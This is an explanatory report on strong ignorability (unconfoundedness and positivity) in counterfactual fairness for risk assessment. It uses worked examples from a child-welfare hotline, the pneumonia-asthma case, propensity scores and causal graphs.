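# Strong Ignorability in Counterfactual Fairness

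## Decisions, potential outcomes and fairness

Strong ignorability is an assumption in the statistics of cause and effect that lets researchers use the outcomes of people who received one decision as evidence of what would have happened to similar people who received another. It matters to the study of fairness because several ways of judging whether an institution treats groups fairly depend on outcomes that nobody saw. Examples include whether a child whom caseworkers visited would have come to harm without the visit, and whether a patient whom a hospital admitted would have recovered at home. These measures of fairness are called counterfactual because they concern what would have happened under a decision that the institution did not make.

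Institutions in medicine, criminal justice, education and child welfare now use risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a bad outcome is, to help staff decide whom to treat, release or investigate. Developers usually fit a score to past cases and test it on other past cases. Staff had already made a decision in each of those cases, and that decision often changed the outcome. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) argued in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that this method therefore estimates the wrong quantity. It estimates the chance of a bad outcome under past decision practices, but staff need to know the chance under the decision they are considering.

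### A hotline and its records

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to open an investigation into the family. Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 such calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They had over a thousand pieces of information about each call, covering the type of allegation, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone connected with the call, including their age, race, gender, criminal justice history and earlier contact with child welfare services.

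A denotes the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which people fear unfair treatment. X denotes the other recorded characteristics. D is the decision, also called the treatment, with D = 1 if the agency investigates and D = 0 if it does not. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if someone reports the child again within six months and Y = 0 otherwise. S is the risk score, a number between 0 and 1.

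A new report is only a rough sign of harm, but the county can observe one whether or not it investigated the last. Earlier work on the same problem used a more serious outcome, the removal of the child from the home. The county observes removals only for families it investigates, so removals cannot be used to estimate the risk to children in other families.

### Two outcomes for each family, one of them missing

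Before the call worker decides whether to investigate, each family has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome if the agency does not investigate, and Y(1) is the outcome if it does. If Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, an investigation prevents a new report. If both equal 1, a new report follows either way.

Not investigating is the baseline, so Y(0) measures the risk most relevant to the hotline. Child welfare agencies usually try to find the children who would be in greatest danger if left alone. An agency that wanted to find the families an investigation would help most would also need Y(1), because the benefit is the difference between Y(0) and Y(1).

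No record contains both potential outcomes. Imbens and Rubin explain in *Causality* that before treatment each potential outcome could still be observed, but after treatment at most one can be. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is also an unusually severe missing data problem, since at least half of the information needed to calculate a treatment's effect on an individual is absent, as van Buuren notes in *Problem of causal inference*. Collecting more records would not help the county, because each new record would also lack at least one potential outcome.

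An assumption called consistency ties the potential outcomes to the records. It holds that the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the decision actually made:

Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0)

For a family that the agency investigated, D = 1, so the second term is zero and Y equals Y(1). For a family that it did not investigate, Y equals Y(0). This relation can fail, even though it looks like a definition. If "investigation" covers both a short phone call and a month of home visits, Y(1) has no single value until someone says which one is meant.

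Using a score can also change the potential outcomes. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe two ways this might happen in a hospital. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well once admitted may become complacent and give worse care, so that admission is no longer the same treatment as it was in the data. Or the patient may overhear a frightening forecast and respond less well to treatment. They think both effects are negligible when the people who decide do not deliver the treatment, and the forecast either stays with the decision-makers or is shared carefully with patients. The first condition holds fairly well when a hotline worker passes a case to an investigator.

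Writing Y(0) and Y(1) for one family also assumes that its outcome depends on the decision about that family and not on decisions about others, which statisticians call the absence of interference. Siblings are the obvious problem, because if an investigation into one child's care makes the home safer for her brother, his outcome depends on the decision about her as well as the one about him. Coston and colleagues dealt with this by giving all the children in a family the same value of D, and judged it unlikely that opening one case would affect the outcome of another.

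### Scoring the score

Auditors usually test a risk score for fairness by comparing it with the observed outcomes in each group. In an invented county, there are 1,000 calls about each of two groups, and the score has only two values, 0.72 for high risk and 0.16 for low.

| Group | Score | New report (Y = 1) | No new report (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | High (0.72) | 180 | 70 |
| A = 0 | Low (0.16) | 120 | 630 |
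| A = 1 | High (0.72) | 80 | 170 |
| A = 1 | Low (0.16) | 120 | 630 |

The false positive rate is the share of high scores among families with no new report. It is 70 out of 700, or 10 percent, for A = 0 and 170 out of 800, or about 21 percent, for A = 1. The false negative rate is the share of low scores among families with a new report. It is 120 out of 300, or 40 percent, for A = 0 and 120 out of 200, or 60 percent, for A = 1.

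Calibration reverses the comparison, going from the score to the outcome. If a score is well calibrated, about 72 percent of people who score 0.72 go on to have the outcome. In group A = 0, 180 of the 250 high-scoring families had a new report, which is exactly 72 percent. In group A = 1, only 80 of 250 did, or 32 percent. The low score is well calibrated in both groups, with new reports for 120 of the 750 low-scoring families in each.

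This table counts what happened after the agency had acted. Suppose that investigations prevented 100 new reports among the high-scoring families of group A = 1 and none in group A = 0. Without the investigations, those 100 families would move from the right-hand column to the left, and the figures for the two groups would be identical. The score was therefore equally good for both groups at estimating Y(0), which is what the call worker needed to know, and the apparent unfairness came entirely from the agency's success in group A = 1. An auditor with only this table would conclude that the score greatly overstates the danger in that group's high-scoring families, and would probably ask the developers to correct it. The correction would lower the scores of children whom investigations had been protecting.

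Coston and colleagues make the same point with a school example. Teachers have a model that perfectly predicts who will fail an exam without a tutor, and every pupil who gets tutoring passes. The sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys whom the model predicted would fail now pass, so its false positive rate on observed outcomes is higher for boys than for girls, even though it correctly predicted who would fail without a tutor. In a second classroom, the tutoring takes place at lunch and the teachers assign it at random regardless of gender, but the tutor is effective only with boys, so the same gap appears. Assigning treatment even-handedly is therefore not enough to make observed error rates reliable. The observed outcome Y differs from the untreated outcome Y(0) wherever the treatment works, and if it works better or more often in one group, observed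 error rates can differ between groups for that reason alone. Error rates computed against Y(0), called counterfactual error rates, would avoid this problem, but using them requires a way to estimate them.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known real case is a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods produced readable if-then rules. On one dataset, it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

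This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients because, if the rule-learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see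 the weight on asthma and change it by hand. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86 percent of whom had died, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same explanation for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared protective.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used eight methods to build models from 9,847 of those patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30 percent of test patients whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 percent died. That accuracy is impressive, but the test patients had received the same sort of hospital care as the training patients. The records came from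 78 hospitals in 23 states, and all the patients were inpatients.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who worked on the rule-based method, wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that any model from such data depends on the assumption that patients with very low mortality in hospital would not die more often as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues set out the same assumption in their discussion. They added that the ideal remedy, a trial randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home when any clinician would have admitted them.

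The mistake is easy to locate in the notation of potential outcomes. Let D = 1 stand for admission and Y for death. Every patient in the database had D = 1, so every observed Y was a Y(1). The decision to send someone home depends on Y(0), the outcome without admission, and the database contained no Y(0). Zezulka and Genin describe the error as an inference from a low Y, which for asthma patients is roughly Y(1), to a low Y(0). They trace it to an ambiguity in the phrase "low risk". A forecaster can mean that the patient is at low risk if the hospital proceeds as usual, while the admitting doctor takes it to mean low risk whatever the hospital does. They also observe that nobody need have behaved badly for this to happen, since the care was good and the forecasts were accurate by the usual standards.

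The intensive care explanation is less certain than its many retellings suggest. It came from the project's doctors, whom the researchers asked about the odd rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports their answer with a "probably". It adds that people with asthma probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The hospital did not decide how promptly patients arrived, and prompt arrival might protect a patient who then went home as well as one who stayed. The asthma rule alone therefore cannot show how much of the low mortality was due to the treatment and how much to the patients' vigilance. Editing the weight on asthma by hand cannot show this either, because it replaces a misleading number with a doctor's judgement and Y(0) remains unknown.

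### Two questions with one name

Researchers use "counterfactual fairness" for two different questions. The first is what would have happened to a family had the agency not investigated, and whether the score predicts that outcome equally well for every group. Here the decision D is the treatment and Y is the outcome. The second is whether the agency would have reached the same decision about the family had its race been different. In that case the protected attribute A takes the place of the treatment, and the outcome is D or the score.

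Asking what would happen if a person's attributes were different can lead to the opposite decision from asking what would happen if the decision were different. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is likely to fail her exam because parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that treats her as though she had been male all along may conclude that she needs no tutor, whereas a school that asks what will happen to her without a tutor will give her one. They take this as a reason to set aside the question about attributes in settings like theirs. The example is persuasive when the decision provides help, but less so when it imposes a burden. A defendant whose record looks worse because of past discrimination might well want the court to imagine him without it. An investigation by a child welfare agency is arguably both a help and a burden.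 There is also an older doubt about whether the question about attributes is well posed. Holland held that "causes are experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess", a line quoted in the teaching notes *Causes*.

The rest of this report focuses on the question about decisions, where strong ignorability matters most. A call worker could have investigated a given family or left it alone, but the records show the result of only one choice. To estimate Y(0) for the families that the agency investigated, a researcher has to use the outcomes of families that it did not investigate. This is valid if, among families with the same A and X, the choice to investigate was unrelated to the potential outcomes and could have gone either way.

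## What strong ignorability says

Strong ignorability combines two conditions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is independent of the potential outcomes. Positivity means that people with any given recorded characteristics had some chance of each decision. In symbols:

Unconfoundedness: (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X, A

Positivity: 0 < π(x,a) < 1 for every x and a that occur in the population

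The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same values of". The propensity score, π(x,a) = P(D = 1 | X = x, A = a), is the probability of treatment for someone with characteristics x and a.

Suppose that among families whose hotline calls share the same record, including the allegation, ratings, county history and race, 30 percent would have a new report if the agency left them alone. Unconfoundedness requires this figure to be 30 percent both among the families the agency investigated and among those it did not. The two groups must also match on Y(1) and on the joint distribution of the two outcomes. Investigation rates may still vary widely between records, for example from 90 percent of families with an alarming record to 5 percent of those with a mild one.

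In the lecture notes *Causal Inference*, Kang (2025) compares strong ignorability to an experiment in which researchers sort people into blocks and draw lots within each block, giving treatment to 70 percent of one block and 50 percent of another. A researcher who assumes strong ignorability treats past decisions as if they came from such an experiment, although nobody drew lots and the researcher has to estimate the percentages.

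### Where the term comes from

"Ignorable" originally described something a statistician could leave out of a calculation. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, treated the study of causes as a problem of predicting the outcomes that people would have had under treatments they did not receive. In principle, this requires modeling both how people came to receive their treatments and what their outcomes were. Rubin called the process that assigns treatments ignorable if it consists of "known probabilistic functions of recorded values", in which case the statistician does not have to model it.

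Rubin also warned that even when a process is ignorable, conclusions drawn from its data can depend heavily on prior assumptions. Suppose a county investigates every family with a risk score above 0.5 and no others. The recorded score alone determines the decision, so the process is ignorable. But the data include no high-scoring families that were not investigated, so any estimate of Y(0) for high-scoring families is an extrapolation from low-scoring ones.

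Strong ignorability rules this out. Rosenbaum and Rubin defined it as unconfoundedness and positivity together in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (1983), which they had first circulated as a technical report (1981). They took both conditions from the randomised trial. In a properly recorded trial, the records include everything the researchers used to assign treatment that might be related to the outcome, and everyone has a chance of receiving each treatment. They noted that strong ignorability implies ignorability in the 1978 sense, but not the reverse. For example, the decisions of the county with a fixed cut-off are ignorable but violate positivity.

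Later writers disagree about what the word "strong" adds. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) uses it to mean that positivity holds as well as unconfoundedness. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses it to mean that the decision is independent of the pair of potential outcomes, not just of each one separately, and treats positivity as a separate assumption. Unconfoundedness is also called "selection on observables", "exchangeability", "conditional independence" or "no hidden bias", depending on the discipline.

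### One potential outcome or both

Independence from each potential outcome does not guarantee independence from the pair. Suppose 400 people have identical records and staff treat half of them:

| | Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 0 | Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 | Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Untreated | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Y(0) equals 1 for half of the treated and half of the untreated, and so does Y(1). Each potential outcome is therefore independent of the decision, but the pair is not, because staff treated exactly the people whom treatment would not affect. To produce this pattern, staff would have to be able to tell whether treatment would change a person's outcome, but not what the outcome would be. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the difference between separate and joint independence "rather technical" and observes that most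 reasonable statistical models satisfy both. Joint independence matters for principal fairness, which compares people who have the same pair of potential outcomes.

Measures that use only Y(0) need considerably less:

Y(0) ⊥ D | X, A, and π(x,a) < 1

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, rely on this weaker version. They developed a way to adjust an existing risk score so that it approximately satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, which requires a score's counterfactual error rates to be the same in every group. They include the existing score among the recorded characteristics. They also require π to stay below 1 by some fixed margin, because the records never contain Y(0) for families that the agency always investigates. They need no lower limit on π, since Y(0) is recorded for any family that goes uninvestigated.

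The weaker version can also hold when staff act on unrecorded knowledge about Y(1), provided that this knowledge is unrelated to Y(0). A call worker might notice that a parent sounds willing to accept help, and investigate because a visit would help. If willing parents would do no better or worse than others when left alone, Y(0) remains independent of the decision even though Y(1) does not. But a parent open to the county's help may also be more likely to get help from relatives or a doctor, and then Y(0) is related to the decision too. Kang gives the same weaker version for estimating the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, and judges from experience that the practical difference is minor.

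### From observed outcomes to Y(0)

Under these conditions, the average outcome of untreated people with a given record equals the average Y(0) of everyone with that record. The proof starts from the observable quantity:

E[Y | x, a, D = 0]

= E[D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0) | x, a, D = 0], by consistency

= E[Y(0) | x, a, D = 0], because D = 0 removes the first term and leaves Y(0)

= E[Y(0) | x, a], by unconfoundedness for Y(0)

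The first line requires positivity, because if π(x,a) were 1, nobody with the record (x,a) would be untreated and the average would be undefined. That average is μ0(x,a), the mean outcome among untreated people with that record, which a researcher can estimate from data. Expressing a counterfactual quantity in observable terms like this is called identification.

Researchers still have to average the result over the right people. Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 calls about one group, and the record has only two values, serious and mild:

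| Record | Calls | Investigated | Not investigated | New reports among those not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 400 | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 600 | 150 | 450 | 45 |

Of the 550 families the agency left alone, 95 had a new report, or about 17 percent. That rate understates the risk for all 1,000 families, because the agency investigated most of the serious cases. Under unconfoundedness, the 50 percent rate among uninvestigated families with a serious record applies to all 400 families with a serious record, and the 10 percent rate among those with a mild record applies to all 600 with a mild record. Without any investigations, 200 + 60 = 260 of the 1,000 families would have had a new report, or 26 percent.

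### When some people have no chance of a decision

If the agency had investigated all 400 families with a serious record, the 50 percent figure would be missing and the calculation would require a guess, even though the agency did not investigate many other families. Kang points out that the overall chance of treatment can lie strictly between 0 and 1 while the chance for a particular record is exactly 0 or 1. In the pneumonia database, every patient was an inpatient, so positivity failed for every record.

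*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that when a person's propensity score is 1, the untreated outcome may not even be well defined, and that the political scientists King and Zeng call such cases "extreme counterfactuals". If the law required a county to investigate every allegation of a certain kind, it would be unclear what not investigating one of those families could mean. The worker might have broken the law, or the legislature might have passed a different one, and the family's outcome could depend on which of these happened.

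Making unconfoundedness more plausible tends to make positivity less plausible. Unconfoundedness requires a record detailed enough to account for how decisions relate to outcomes, but positivity holds only if decisions also have some randomness that the record does not account for. As a researcher holds more of Allegheny County's thousand-odd pieces of information fixed, fewer families remain to compare, and it becomes more likely that some combination of characteristics made the decision certain. The textbook cites a 2021 paper in which D'Amour and colleagues argued that keeping propensity scores away from 0 and 1 is a demanding assumption when there are many characteristics.

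Researchers can look for failures of positivity by estimating π and checking for values close to 0 or 1. They have no such check for unconfoundedness, because it concerns what would have happened to investigated families without the investigation.

### The propensity score theorem

With a thousand characteristics, hardly any two families have the same record. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that exact matches are unnecessary, because if treatment is strongly ignorable given X and A, it is also strongly ignorable given the single number π(X,A).

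The case of people whose propensity score is 0.3 shows why. Their records may differ, but each record has a 0.3 chance of treatment. By unconfoundedness, people with the same record have that chance whatever their potential outcomes, so 30 percent of the people with any given pair of potential outcomes received treatment. The decision is therefore independent of the potential outcomes among people with this score, and the same argument works for any other score.

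The textbook reproduces an example with real data from another 1983 paper by Rosenbaum and Rubin, comparing surgical with medical treatment for 1,515 patients. It divides the patients into five equal groups by their estimated chance of surgery. In the lowest group, 26 patients had surgery and 277 had medical treatment, while in the highest, 234 had surgery and 69 had medical treatment. Surgical patients improved more often in all five groups. Overall, about 70 percent of surgical patients improved, compared with 36 percent of medical patients. Giving the five groups equal weight reduces the surgical figure to 67 percent and leaves the medical figure almost unchanged.

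Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that treated and untreated people with the same propensity score have the same distribution of recorded characteristics. This is true whether or not unconfoundedness holds. A researcher who finds the recorded characteristics well balanced therefore has evidence that the estimated propensity scores are good, but no evidence about unrecorded characteristics.

Studies of fairness need to account for group membership as well as the propensity score. Two families with a propensity score of 0.3 may belong to different groups and face different risks, so a comparison within that score would average across both groups. Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem also covers finer comparisons, such as those among people with the same propensity score and the same sex. A researcher can therefore hold both A and the score fixed and estimate Y(0) separately for each group.

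### Observed outcomes and treatment effects

Unconfoundedness requires the decision to be independent of the potential outcomes given X. People sometimes summarise this as "the decision is independent of the outcome", which is wrong if "the outcome" means the observed Y. Suppose that half of the families with a certain record would have a new report if left alone, but only 20 percent would have one after an investigation. If the agency tosses a coin to decide whether to investigate each family, unconfoundedness holds, but the observed rates are 50 percent among uninvestigated families and 20 percent among investigated ones because the investigations work. *A Framework for Inferring Causality from Multi-Relational Observational Data using Conditional Independence* (2017) makes the general point that, when the potential outcomes are independent of treatment given X, the observed outcome can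 also be independent of treatment only if the average effect is zero.

The opposite case, in which the decision is unrelated to the observed outcome but unconfoundedness fails badly, is more dangerous. Suppose that workers recognise the families at greatest risk from something the record omits. Half of the families they investigate would otherwise have a new report. The investigation reduces this to 20 percent, which is also the rate among the families they don't investigate. A researcher who assumed unconfoundedness would conclude that investigations have no effect, when they prevent 30 new reports for every 100 families investigated.

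### Ignorability and fair treatment

Strong ignorability is not a standard of fairness. One proposed standard of fair treatment is that people with the same Y(0) should have the same chance of treatment whatever their group:

D ⊥ A | Y(0)

Mishler and colleagues call a violation of this condition "discriminatory disparate impact". In their example, among defendants who would not reoffend if released, a court detains black defendants more often than white defendants.

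Unconfoundedness and fair treatment compare different people, and either can hold without the other. Unconfoundedness requires that people in the same group with the same record have the same chance of treatment, whatever their potential outcomes. Fair treatment compares people in different groups who have the same Y(0).

Suppose the agency decides by lottery, investigating 60 percent of families in group A = 0 and 40 percent in group A = 1. The lottery does not use potential outcomes, and every family has a chance of each decision, so strong ignorability holds. The treatment is still unfair, because among families that would have a new report if not investigated, the agency investigates 60 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, and the same is true of families that would not.

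Now suppose that call workers hear some unrecorded sign over the phone that tells them exactly which families would have a new report if left alone. They investigate those families and no others, so D = Y(0). In both groups, they investigate every family with Y(0) = 1 and no family with Y(0) = 0, so their decisions are fair in this sense. Unconfoundedness fails for every record shared by both kinds of family, because Y(0) still determines the decision among families with that record.

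A researcher who assumed unconfoundedness here would also get the fairness question wrong. Suppose that 40 percent of families in group A = 0 and 20 percent in group A = 1 have Y(0) = 1, and that every record includes both kinds of family. No family that the workers left alone had a new report, so μ0 is zero for every record, and the researcher would conclude that no family had been at risk. The agency would then appear to have investigated 40 percent of the harmless families in group A = 0 and 20 percent in group A = 1, and the researcher would report discrimination even though the workers had made no mistakes.

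### What staff can know beyond the record

When unconfoundedness does hold, the rate of treatment among people with a given Y(0) follows from the propensity score:

P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = a)

= Σₓ P(D = 1 | X = x, Y(0) = y, A = a) · P(X = x | Y(0) = y, A = a), by averaging over records

= Σₓ π(x,a) · P(X = x | Y(0) = y, A = a), by unconfoundedness for Y(0)

= E[π(X,a) | Y(0) = y, A = a]

In the county with serious and mild records, the agency investigates 75 percent of families with a serious record and 25 percent of those with a mild one. Of the 260 families with Y(0) = 1, 200 have a serious record and 60 a mild one, so the agency investigates 150 + 15 = 165 of them, or 63 percent. Of the 740 families with Y(0) = 0, it investigates 285, or 39 percent. The agency investigates families at risk more often than others, but only because they more often have a serious record. Among families with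 a serious record, it investigates 75 percent whether or not they are at risk.

The same formula shows how one rule can treat two groups unequally. Suppose the agency also receives 1,000 calls about a second group, of which only 200 have a serious record. The chance of investigation and the risk for each type of record are the same as before. This group has 180 families with Y(0) = 1, 100 with a serious record and 80 with a mild one. The agency investigates 75 + 20 = 95 of them, or 53 percent, compared with 63 percent in the first group. Treatment can therefore be unfair in this sense even when strong ignorability holds and staff apply the same rule to everyone.

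Some readers will take that as a reason to doubt the standard, and there are others. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied the corresponding requirement for college admissions. Under this requirement, applicants who would graduate if admitted must have the same chance of admission in every group, and so must applicants who would not. They considered decision-makers who agree on how to rank applicants within each group but differ in how much they value diversity. They proved that, under mild conditions and for almost every population, any policy that meets the requirement has a feasible alternative that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, an alternative policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

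Their decisions come from an algorithm that uses only the record and an independent random number, so unconfoundedness holds by construction. Hotline workers also hear the caller's voice, and may ask questions whose answers they never enter. If this helps them tell which families are at risk, they will investigate those families more often than others with the same record, and unconfoundedness will fail. A researcher who assumes unconfoundedness is therefore assuming that experienced staff either know nothing about Y(0) beyond what the record contains or do not act on what they know.

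Whether staff have such insight is partly an empirical question. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with a risk algorithm, tests whether the actions in advisers' meeting logs are related to students' later grades or persistence, holding fixed the information available to the algorithm. For example, an adviser might know about a family emergency that isn't in the algorithm's data. The study treats such a relation as necessary but not sufficient evidence of expertise, and recommends looking for further evidence about how advisers decide. Grades are observed outcomes that the advisers' help may have changed, so the relation could appear even if advisers had no extra insight.

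*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming that every outcome is observable and that the human prediction does not affect it. These assumptions are reasonable when nobody acts on the forecast, but not when a call worker's judgement leads to an investigation.

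## What the condition requires of common causes

Whether a call worker's private knowledge breaks unconfoundedness depends on where that knowledge comes from and what else it is related to. Researchers often check this with a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. They draw the arrows based on what they know or believe about the institution, then apply mechanical rules to determine whether unconfoundedness follows.

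### The hotline as a graph

This example includes only calls about one group, so A is the same for everyone. As before, X is the call record, D the decision and Y the outcome. U is the worker's unrecorded impression of the call together with the danger at home that gave rise to it, because the danger might cause a new report but the impression alone would not. The graph has five arrows. Workers act on both the record and their impressions, so it includes X → D and U → D. X and U are both related to later harm, so it also includes X → Y and U → Y. The fifth arrow, D → Y, is the effect of investigating.

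A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Apart from D → Y, two paths connect the decision to the outcome: D ← X → Y and D ← U → Y. These are back-door paths, meaning they start with an arrow pointing into D. Because of them, investigated families would differ from other families in their rate of new reports even if investigations had no effect.

Holding X fixed, by comparing only families with the same record, blocks the path through X. The path through U stays open because U was not recorded and so can't be held fixed. In general, holding a variable fixed blocks any path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet there, as they do at C in P → C ← Q. Such a variable is called a common effect, or collider. It blocks the path by default, and holding it or anything it affects fixed opens the path.

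The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned these rules into a test, the back-door criterion, in 1993. A set of recorded characteristics satisfies it if the decision affects none of them and holding them fixed blocks every back-door path. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, call such a set sufficient because it guarantees unconfoundedness. The guarantee holds because Y(0) is the outcome with the decision D set to zero, so only an open back-door path, and not the effect of investigating, could connect Y(0) to D.

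### Whether the record must include every common cause

The usual explanation of unconfoundedness, that the record must include all common causes of the decision and the outcome, is too strong in some cases and too weak in others if taken literally. Zezulka and Genin (2024) give this explanation in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, a study of unemployment services, and Coston and colleagues give much the same one for the hotline.

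Suppose 1,000 families have identical records except for a rating of high or low, which the worker enters after hearing the call. Half of the families are in a danger that the worker can partly sense but the form does not ask about. If left alone, 60 percent of those in danger would be reported again, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

| Rating | Families | In danger | New report if left alone |
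|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Low | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The agency investigates 80 percent of high-rated families and 20 percent of low-rated ones, and nothing except the rating influences its choice. Among high-rated families, 80 percent of both the investigated and the uninvestigated are therefore in danger, and half of each group would have a new report if left alone. The back-door path is D ← rating ← U → Y, and holding the rating fixed blocks it. A researcher who has the ratings can therefore estimate Y(0) correctly even though no database contains the danger itself. Without the ratings, the researcher would be comparing groups that differ in risk, because 44 percent of investigated families would have had a new report if left alone, compared with 26 percent of uninvestigated ones.

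This works only if danger affects the decision solely through the rating. If workers also investigate some low-rated families because of a worry they left out of the rating, the arrow U → D returns and the path through it is open.

A recorded variable can also block a path between the unrecorded cause and the outcome. Hernán and Robins give the example of airborne particles and heart disease. Weather affects the level of particles and also the level of other pollutants, which cause heart disease. A researcher who has measured the other pollutants does not need to measure the weather.

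### How a longer record can create bias

A record that omits no common cause can still fail the condition because of something it includes. In a hypothetical group of 400 families, half live near a county office and half have serious conflict at home, with 100 families in each combination. Living near an office makes an investigation more likely, and conflict makes a new report more likely. Workers know nothing about the conflict, and distance has no effect on new reports, so the decision and the outcome have no common cause. The agency investigates 80 percent of the families nearby and 20 percent of those far away. Without an investigation, 50 percent of the families with conflict and 10 percent of the others would have a new report. That is 30 percent of both the investigated and the uninvestigated families, so a plain average over the uninvestigated families correctly gives the rate for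 all 400 if none were investigated.

Suppose the researcher also holds fixed whether the family had earlier contact with the county. Every family did, except those that live far away and have no conflict. Earlier contact is a common effect of distance and conflict, and holding it fixed makes the two related, because a family that had contact despite living far away must have conflict. Uninvestigated families mostly live far away. Among families with earlier contact, about 43 percent of the uninvestigated would have a new report if left alone, against 32 percent of the investigated. Using this additional part of the record makes the estimate worse, raising it from the correct 30 percent to 35 percent when averaged over all 400 families.

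Dropping earlier contact from the analysis solves the problem here, but it might not at a real hotline, where workers probably know about earlier contact and act on it. An open path would then run from the decision through earlier contact to conflict and new reports. Dropping contact would leave this path open, and holding contact fixed would open the path through distance. Hernán and Robins call this bias intractable with the variables at hand, so the researcher would need another variable, such as the family's distance from the office.

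Adjusting for variables that the decision changed is a more obvious hazard. Suppose the agency investigates half of all families by lottery, and the database records which homes the police visited the following month. Police visit every dangerous home that the agency left alone, but only half of the dangerous homes that it investigated, and they visit no safe homes. Among homes without a police visit, all the uninvestigated ones are safe, while some of the investigated ones are dangerous. Comparing families with the same police record would therefore make the investigated families' Y(0) look too low, even though they were chosen at random. For this reason, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) defines a "sufficient covariate" as one that restores ignorability and is available before treatment. In administrative data, the timing can be hard to establish. If a call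 worker fills in the danger rating after deciding to investigate, and raises it to justify the decision, adjusting for the rating no longer restores ignorability as it did in the earlier example.

### Unconfoundedness and the back-door criterion are not equivalent

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is not quite right to state that strong ignorability is equivalent to the back-door criterion, or that identifying causal effects in Pearl's framework requires that criterion.

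The following example is a counterexample to the equivalence. Suppose the agency decides by lottery, then posts a leaflet to most of the investigated families and a few of the others, all chosen at random. Nobody reads it, so the graph is leaflet ← D → Y. A record that includes the leaflet fails the back-door criterion because the decision affects who gets one. But among families with a leaflet, the investigated and the uninvestigated have the same distribution of Y(0), since only the lottery and chance determined who received one. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) uses the same three-variable graph to show that adjusting for a variable can be valid when the criterion fails. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) give a medical version in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*. A patient takes a drug, later begins to abuse alcohol, and has the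 outcome measured before the alcohol has had time to damage the liver. They replace the back-door criterion with the adjustment criterion, which allows some variables that the decision affected. They proved that whenever a set of variables fails the adjustment criterion, adjusting for that set gives the wrong answer in some model with the same graph.

Khademi and colleagues' claim is defensible, at least for unconfoundedness. The leaflet example assumes that whether a family would get a leaflet if investigated is unrelated to what would happen to it if not investigated. No experiment could check this, because it would have to observe the same family under both decisions. Hernán and Robins prefer causal models without such assumptions. In those models, unconfoundedness for a single potential outcome does imply the back-door criterion, provided that no two open paths cancel exactly. But the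 reverse implication is weaker. Richardson and Robins point out that their graphs, which avoid assumptions of this kind, do not impose independence from the pair Y(0), Y(1), so the back-door criterion implies the joint form of unconfoundedness only with a further assumption.

Strong ignorability also includes positivity, which a causal graph usually does not show. The covariates in a record can satisfy the back-door criterion even when every family with a serious allegation has a propensity score of 1.

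In practice, the difference between the two conditions matters little for choosing which variables to adjust for. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* proves that if a researcher removes every unnecessary variable from a valid adjustment set, the remaining variables satisfy the back-door criterion. The leaflet is one of these unnecessary variables, so the set stays valid without it.

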